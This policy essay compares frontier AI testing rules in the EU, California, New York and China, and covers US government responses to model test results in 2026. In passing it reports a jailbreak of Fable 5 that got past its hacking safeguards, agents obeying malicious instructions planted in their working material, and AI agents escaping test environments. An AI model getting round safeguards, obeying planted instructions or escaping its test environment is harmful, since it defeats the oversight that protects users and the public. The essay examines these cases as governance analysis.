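C ≈ 6 × N × D

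Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is well below the American threshold but almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and a high threshold exempts universities and small companies, which cannot afford such training runs.

Compute is a poor measure of danger when developers find ways to reach the same ability with less of it. DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention in early 2025 for strong reasoning at a low training cost, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the compute that triggers the EU's stricter duties, yet R1 was better at mathematics than Llama 3.1 405B.

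Models below a fixed compute threshold also become more capable each year. If the compute needed for a given ability halves annually, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 takes only 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Improvements made after training widen the gap. Davidson and colleagues found that many of these techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. A threshold can also miss specialised models, because a small model trained on genetic sequences might be more useful for making a virus than a large chatbot. Order 14110 therefore set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

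Compute is more useful for deciding which models to examine than for deciding which are dangerous. The EU's AI Act largely uses it this way. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", its term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, but the provider can contest this. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk.

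### The EU's duties and its Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyber-attack. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its provider. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists risks that providers must address, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

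The Act gives few details about the evaluations. Independent experts supplied them in the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. The Code says developers will often need to adopt "at least the state of the art". They can use a less advanced method only if it conclusively rules out systemic risk.

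When eliciting a model's capabilities, the developer has to match the abilities of likely attackers and the way people will use the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the developer's methods must minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. These methods include adjusting the computation available during the test, adding tools and giving the model extra training. A developer that tested a hacking agent with a small token budget and no tools would therefore struggle to defend a low score.

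Under the Code's standard of rigour, test results should be free of methodological faults, informative about behaviour outside the test, and reproducible by others. The developer must also give its evaluation team enough time, computing power and expertise.

Qualified outside evaluators must assess the model too, with two exceptions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that a developer can skip this if the model is as safe as one already shown to be safe, or if the developer cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could matter a good deal, because few organisations can do the work, and a developer that offers unattractive terms will find even fewer. The access evaluators should get can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, which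 is far more than most outside testers had in 2024.

The developer then reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a template for companies following the Code, a company also has to explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, estimate when its models will reach higher risk levels, monitor them after release and say who is responsible for each risk. The Code sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, depending on the harm.

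A company can choose not to sign the Code and show in other ways that it complies with the Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, says that signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The Commission can also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But following the Code does not create the presumption of conformity that comes with following a cited European standard. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused but has the same legal duties.

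### The Commission's first requests

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines. The Act limits these fines to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can also interview a company's employees, and whistleblowers can contact it confidentially. It was adding 38 staff to monitor companies, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7.

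According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. It asked one group of developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent a second set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. The requests are binding, and a company can be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

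etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) links the requests to that summer's escapes from test environments. It also reports that the Commission was still building secure facilities in which to test the most advanced models. The AI Office therefore had the legal power to run its own evaluations before it had everything it needed to use that power.

By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Arab48 says the replies concern safety and security, but Mondaq says these companies received the questions about training data and copyright, so it is unclear how many developers had to explain their safety tests. The Commission had not named the companies, and a request for information does not mean a company has broken the law.

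### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), the law requires developers to:

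- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk;
- publish a report before offering a new frontier model to others;
- send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services;
- report critical safety incidents.

*California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A large developer must describe in its framework how it assesses its models, follow that framework and summarise the results, but the law does not specify a test for this risk. The developer must also disclose how much it used outside evaluators, though it does not have to use any.

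This turns a developer's voluntary promises into legal duties, though the developer still writes the promises and may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A demanding framework therefore carries more legal risk than a vague one, which gives developers a reason to write vague ones. Publication partly offsets this incentive because customers, journalists and rivals can compare the frameworks.

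Amendments weakened the bill before it passed. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept assessments of models used inside the company confidential. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Developers might therefore not have to report an agent that escaped from a test and broke into another company's network without injuring anyone, even though such an escape is a useful warning.

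Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version uses California's definition of a frontier model and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, its $500 million revenue threshold for large developers.

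New York's law, like California's, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk but does not prescribe specific tests. The clearest difference is the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to a summary by the legislative tracker BillTrack50. New York will also have a supervisory office within its Department of Financial Services. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* notes that this office can accept federal rules or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports, which could spare companies from reporting the same event twice.

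The amendments also cut New York's maximum penalties by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that the attorney general can seek these penalties when a large developer fails to publish a required document or report an incident. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005 per cent of revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million. Bad publicity may deter such a company more than either state's penalty.

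### China's numerical tests

China sets numerical requirements, while the EU and the American states rely on general duties. Its rules of July 2023 require a security assessment and a filing from any generative AI service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, whatever its training compute. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, specifies the assessment in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024).

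A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) gives its start date as 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The main figures are the same in both documents:

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
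|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 questions on 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | Not applicable | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | Not applicable | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

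The company must update its question banks at least once a month. It must also maintain a library of at least 10,000 keywords for finding forbidden content and update it weekly.

The two refusal tests are well designed as a pair, because a model that refused everything would pass the first but fail the second. The questions a model must answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot cannot avoid politics altogether and has to give answers that the authorities accept.

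The 90 per cent pass mark is less demanding than it looks. If a service gives 900 acceptable answers to 1,000 questions, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for its true rate runs from 88 to 92 per cent. A service that gives acceptable answers 89 per cent of the time would reach the pass mark about one time in six. With five fresh samples, it would have roughly a 60 per cent chance of passing at least once. The score also pools all 31 risks. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 questions on the promotion of terrorism or extremism, so a service could fail all of them and lose 2.5 percentage points.

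The 31 risks fall into five groups: eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven violations of other people's rights, and two kinds of inaccurate or unhelpful answer in sensitive services such as medicine. TC260-003 also had a general section telling companies to pay attention to deception, self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for them. The national standard drops that section. A model could therefore pass every numerical test without anyone measuring whether it could help an amateur make a virus.

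### How filing decides access to the Chinese market

The company can run the tests itself or hire an outside assessor. Under TC260-003, if it assessed itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance had to sign the report. A company that missed a requirement could continue its application by explaining the failure and setting out a plan to correct it.

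The authorities then test the service themselves. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process between April and June 2024. Companies gave provincial officials test accounts before launch and sometimes retrained the model several times until the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, was satisfied. A company could not formally fail, but it could be stuck retraining and retesting for a long time. Researchers disagree about whether to call this registration or licensing. The rules call it a filing, but officials can withhold acceptance, which makes it closer to a licence.

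The Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted 1,245 filings by 31 October 2026, up from 190 in August 2024, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). It accepted 133 of these in September and October 2026. The regulator does not publish unsuccessful applications, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the tests keep a service off the market. The rapid growth suggests either that the process has become routine or that companies have learned what officials want.

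The regulator can take down public services that have not filed, particularly if they are popular or generate illegal content, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). In 2025 a national campaign targeted unfiled models, and Mondaq reports that platforms guided by the Shanghai authorities had removed more than 2,700 rule-breaking AI agents by June.

| Regime | Trigger | Test required | Who runs it | Who sees the results | Consequence of a bad result |
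|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for biological models | None specified; report red-team results | Developer | Federal government | None set by the order |
| EU | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | Developer; also outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | AI Office; the public sees at most a summary | Commission can demand safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
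| California | 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Developer; outsiders optional | Public sees summaries; the state gets internal-use assessments in confidence | None automatically; up to $1 million for breaking the disclosure rules or the framework |
| New York, from 2027 | Same as California | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Developer | Public and state authorities | None automatically; up to $1 million, then $3 million, for breaches |
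| China | Public service able to shape opinion | Question banks with fixed pass marks | Company or its contractor, then the authorities | Authorities | Company changes the model and tries again; no launch until accepted |

### A fixed test or the state of the art

China's approach clearly defines failure. A service fails if only 899 of 1,000 answers are acceptable, and the company cannot dispute it. But the tests become outdated. Between February 2024 and November 2025, AI systems progressed from answering questions to carrying out long tasks with software tools, but the pass marks did not change. None of the question-bank tests measures what an agent does when it has access to a network.

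The standard sets the size of the question bank and the subjects it covers, but the company writes the questions, so it can pass more easily by writing easier ones. The main check on this is the officials' own tests, which they do not publish.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out numerical performance indicators, which its drafters had considered, and told readers not to expect any in the final version. That was sensible for frontier models. A rule written in July 2025 that set a budget of 2.5 million tokens for hacking tests would have been obsolete within a year, because UK AISI gave Mythos Preview 100 million.

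The term "state of the art" is a weak standard because someone has to decide what it means, and developers employ many of the people who know. If the AI Office objected to a test of whether a model would deceive its monitors, the developer could reply that no better method had been established, and it might be right. Government institutes and independent evaluators reduce developers' influence over the standard when they publish better methods, but a company can adopt such a method immediately or spend a year arguing that it does not suit its model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code itself could shape expectations of frontier developers around the world.

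It would be better to put the requirements that go out of date slowly into law and let a regulator revise the rest. A law can safely require that testing happen before release, that outside testers get a version of the model without safeguards, and that the report state the token budget, the number of runs and the margin of error. The regulator could publish minimum methods for each risk every year, and developers that used other methods would have to show that theirs were at least as good. California and New York could add such a duty without setting a pass mark themselves.

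This would give officials considerable discretion, and companies would lobby them over every revision. The regulator would also need to understand the tests at least as well as the companies do, and 38 extra staff may not be enough for that.

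## What governments have done with test results

In June 2026 the US government's response to a safety finding took two leading AI models offline for 19 days. The government did not use any law on AI testing, and the letter that started the shutdown contained no details of the evidence.

A government decision that follows a test result may have other causes. The best evidence that the result led to the decision would be a dated result, an official who cites it, and signs that the government would otherwise have decided differently. Officials seldom make all of this public, so outsiders have to infer most such links from timing, leaks and companies' statements.

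### Mythos Preview and the June order

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. UK AISI reported that month that the model could take over a simulated company network. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes the order as a clear response to Mythos and other increasingly powerful models.

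This is the reporter's inference. The order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), names no model and cites no test, but there is good circumstantial evidence for the link. The order's benchmark measures only hacking, where Mythos Preview stood out, whereas the 2023 order also covered biological weapons. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* describes the order as the first in which this administration, which had favoured deregulation, directly confronted the security risks of advanced models. The flaws in real software probably impressed officials more than the simulated attacks did, because a flaw in a browser they use every day is easier to understand.

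The same test results were compatible with three versions of the order, and officials chose between them for other reasons. According to Tom's Hardware, an early draft would have made the review mandatory, and a later one would have given the government 90 days with each model. The signed order makes the review voluntary and allows up to 30 days.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and went to a limited group. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about both.

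The administration's letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either of two models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The Congressional Research Service describes this less precisely, saying the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model.

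Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations let it require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

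Both grounds were weaker than they look. The department had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also counted use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not one. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now. A rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence is also an odd basis for a restriction that covered Canadians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to cancel the directive.

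The evidence came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also develops competing models. According to reports from several American outlets, collected in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, Amazon's researchers used a series of prompts to get information about cyber-attacks that Fable 5 was supposed to withhold. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was among the technology leaders who took their concerns to senior officials, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, this was closer to an informal government test than to an unprompted complaint from a rival.

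Semafor reported that officials also suspected that a group linked to China had used the same method, but it could not establish the basis for their suspicion. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this with the company and that it blocks access from China.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious the finding was. The government had given the company only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Before the release, the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal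 jailbreak.

The later finding was still relevant despite the pre-release tests, but Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much harm the weakness could do. Anthropic made a marginal risk argument, that attackers gained nothing they could not get elsewhere. If that was right, the suspension removed very little risk and interrupted a product that the company says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and the government may have had classified evidence that it did not share.

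Amazon's finding very probably triggered the suspension. Several news organisations reported the connection, and Anthropic's account is consistent with it. It is much less clear whether the finding justified the suspension. Even some supporters of export controls on AI thought the measure was too broad. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that it stopped Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research.

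### How the models came back

On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

Before then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the jailbreak. The Miami Herald reports that the classifier stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that CAISI tested and approved the new safeguards before the government lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). These accounts make it fairly likely that a government test influenced the decision to let the model return, though neither includes CAISI's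 results.

The 99 per cent figure is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose that the classifier missed exactly 1 attempt in 100 and that attempts were independent. The chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts would be:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Anthropic monitors for repeated attacks and might close the account first, so the real chance is probably lower. The figure applies only to Amazon's technique, not to others that attackers might find. The classifier used in the fix also blocked some ordinary coding requests and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8.

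Anthropic also promised to give the government access to future models and safeguards before release and to share information about jailbreaks and misuse, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared standard for judging how severe a jailbreak is. Such a standard would have been useful in June, when Anthropic and the government agreed that a jailbreak existed but had no common way to decide whether it mattered.

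The suspension also affected OpenAI, which had received no such letter. OpenAI showed the government what its GPT-5.6 models could do and then, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Sam Altman said the administration had approved the partners. Neither side pointed to a test result that made the delay necessary. OpenAI's consent was only partly voluntary, because a competitor had just lost its best product for failing to reach agreement with officials.

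### Tests of Chinese models

The American centre has been much more willing to publish its tests of Chinese models. On 30 September 2025, as CAISI, it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better, especially at software engineering and hacking. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party.

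These measurements are useful for anyone choosing a model, but a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also complied with nearly all harmful requests in the joint tests of 2024. The two results aren't closely comparable because the prompts and jailbreaks differed. They do suggest that DeepSeek's weak safeguards were a problem American companies had recently had too, rather than a specifically Chinese one. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it to remove its refusals, so its resistance to jailbreaks is a poor measure of what a determined criminal could do with it.

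The choice of subject was political. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for testing Chinese models for agreement with party positions, and Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The politics don't make the results wrong, but a testing body that publishes critical reports on foreign products and nothing on domestic ones gives buyers a distorted picture.

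The US Navy and the state of Texas told staff not to use DeepSeek in January 2025, eight months before the evaluation was published, so the published tests can't explain these first restrictions. The Navy and Texas were mainly worried about data going to China, which a test of a model's answers does not measure.

Later proposals also restrict models by origin rather than performance. The CHINA FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 1 October 2026, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that depends on them, according to MeriTalk. As described, the ban would apply even to a Chinese model that passed every security test. One argument for such a ban is that tests may miss a hidden weakness and checking each new model takes time. But that argument rests on distrust of the supplier, and CAISI's scores add little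 support for it.

After the Chinese model Kimi K3 was released in summer 2026, the US government turned to trade and sanctions powers. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models Closed Minds* points out that the government said it was responding to fraudulent access to American models and chip smuggling. The joint British and American evaluation had found Kimi K3 worse at hacking than the leading closed American models, which gave little reason for sanctions. Published tests have given American politicians figures to quote about Chinese AI, but there is little evidence that the tests changed what the government bought or restricted.

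### A benchmark that only the government can see

Executive Order 14409 was supposed to put the government's dealings with American developers on a more regular footing. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with the following steps:

1. Agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on reaches the threshold.
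3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, consults other officials and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

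The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models. Because the benchmark measures only hacking, a model able to help an amateur make a biological virus could fall outside the process. The Congressional Research Service says that the order provides no new money, and that storing sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems could make those systems a target for hackers.

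A White House official said the agencies had met their 1 August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). On 13 October, Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) wrote that it had still not appeared and called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. He also says it is unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose much of its pre-release access to American models.

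Some secrecy is justified. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a public benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Keeping the tasks secret also guards against contamination. But she objects that the secrecy covers much more than the tasks. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give Congress's auditors a role, and even a model's developers may not learn its score if they lack security clearance.

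The NSA also plays a large part in setting the threshold and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch mistakes. For example, if a fault in the test environment stopped a model from using its tools, as happened in the public tests of OpenAI's o1, the model would score too low and the NSA would mistakenly leave it off the list. The Federation proposes third-party assessments by research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already do classified work for the government and do not depend on AI companies for money. NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, and the agencies would still make the final decision.

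Those criteria matter because a bank or security firm that can use the newest model to search software for flaws a month before everyone else has an advantage. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the process could be used as a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk.

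*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests publishing the thresholds and classifying the methods. Export controls have similarly set public limits on encryption strength and computer performance for decades. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can count the bits in an encryption key but cannot calculate a model's score on a test it has never seen. A developer that knew the threshold might also aim just below it. Describing the threshold in words would still help, for example as the ability to take over a small, undefended network without human assistance. UK AISI already reports results in similar terms without revealing how to solve its cyber ranges.

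### Voluntary or mandatory review

On 10 November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release and after substantial changes, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to check whether the models could help with serious cyber-attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

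| | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Mandatory for covered models |
| Dangers examined | Hacking | Hacking; chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
| Government's time | Up to 30 days | 30 days, with a possible 30 more |
| After an unfavourable result | The order sets no consequence | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |
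| Status | In force since June 2026 | In committee |

The best argument for mandatory review is that under a voluntary system, a developer whose model would do badly has the strongest reason to stay out, and a careful developer that takes part may fall a month behind a less careful rival. Gottheimer adds that private evaluators lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. The events of June also suggest that without a law on reviewing models, alarmed officials will use powers meant for other purposes. A statute with deadlines would restrain officials as well as companies. Anthropic itself, while objecting to the suspension, wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

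The best argument against it is that the tests are not good enough to justify a veto. Capability tests can miss abilities that appear with a larger token budget, and officials still have to judge how much harm a given score implies. If the reasons for a recommendation are classified, a company may be unable to challenge a mistake, and an administration could delay a firm it dislikes without explaining why. Delay also sets back defenders, who could use the same model to fix the flaws it helps attackers find. An American law would not stop anybody from downloading a comparable model released in China.

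The bill's effect would depend heavily on what counts as a substantial change. If five companies each released six covered models or major updates a year, the NSA would have 30 reviews to do annually. If each review took 30 days, an average of about 2.5 would be under way at once (30 × 30/365). If each company released weekly updates and these counted as substantial, there would be 260 reviews a year and about 21 under way at once. An agency with too few testers would then miss deadlines, and models would go on sale without the required review.

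The objections to letting a classified score block a release are strong, but they are much weaker against requiring developers to hand over the model. Compulsory access would close the main gap in the voluntary system, even if the NSA could only issue warnings. Legislators could add a power to delay release for clearly defined dangers, provided that the reasons are given in writing and a judge has clearance to read them.

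### Britain

In Britain, UK AISI passes test results to ministers, but ministers have no legal power to stop a release because of them. The government's AI update of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. The results can still affect advice, spending and the government's own defences. For example, when UK AISI reported in December that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyber range, British security agencies warned of a major shift in AI's ability to attack.

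This leaves Britain with some of the best public measurements of frontier models but very little control over the models themselves. For example, UK AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards, but the US government made the decision that led to the model's suspension in June and cut off British users. Read literally, the letter required a licence even for UK AISI to keep testing the model.

### How strong the evidence is

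In the table, "strong" means that several independent accounts, including one from a party involved, support the link between finding and decision. "Moderate" means that timing and some reporting support the link. "Weak" means that the decision came first or had another stated reason. The grades do not measure whether the decision was right.

| Finding | Who produced it | Decision | Evidence of a link |
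|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability, April 2026 | Anthropic and UK AISI | Executive Order 14409 | Moderate: timing and subject fit, but the order cites no test |
| Jailbreak of Fable 5, June 2026 | Amazon | Licence requirement that led to the suspension | Strong: press reports and Anthropic's account agree, though the letter gave no details |
| Check of Fable 5's new safeguards, June 2026 | CAISI, according to the Miami Herald | End of the export controls | Moderate: Lutnick's remarks fit, but neither account gives the results |
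| GPT-5.6's abilities, June 2026 | OpenAI, in a preview for officials | Release to approved partners first | Weak for a test result; strong for government pressure |
| DeepSeek evaluation, September 2025 | CAISI | Bans on official devices | Weak: the first bans came eight months earlier |
| Kimi K3 evaluation, July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Trade and sanctions measures | Weak: the government gave other reasons |
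| Zero Energy results, December 2026 | UK AISI | Public warning by British security agencies | Moderate: the results and the warning appeared together |
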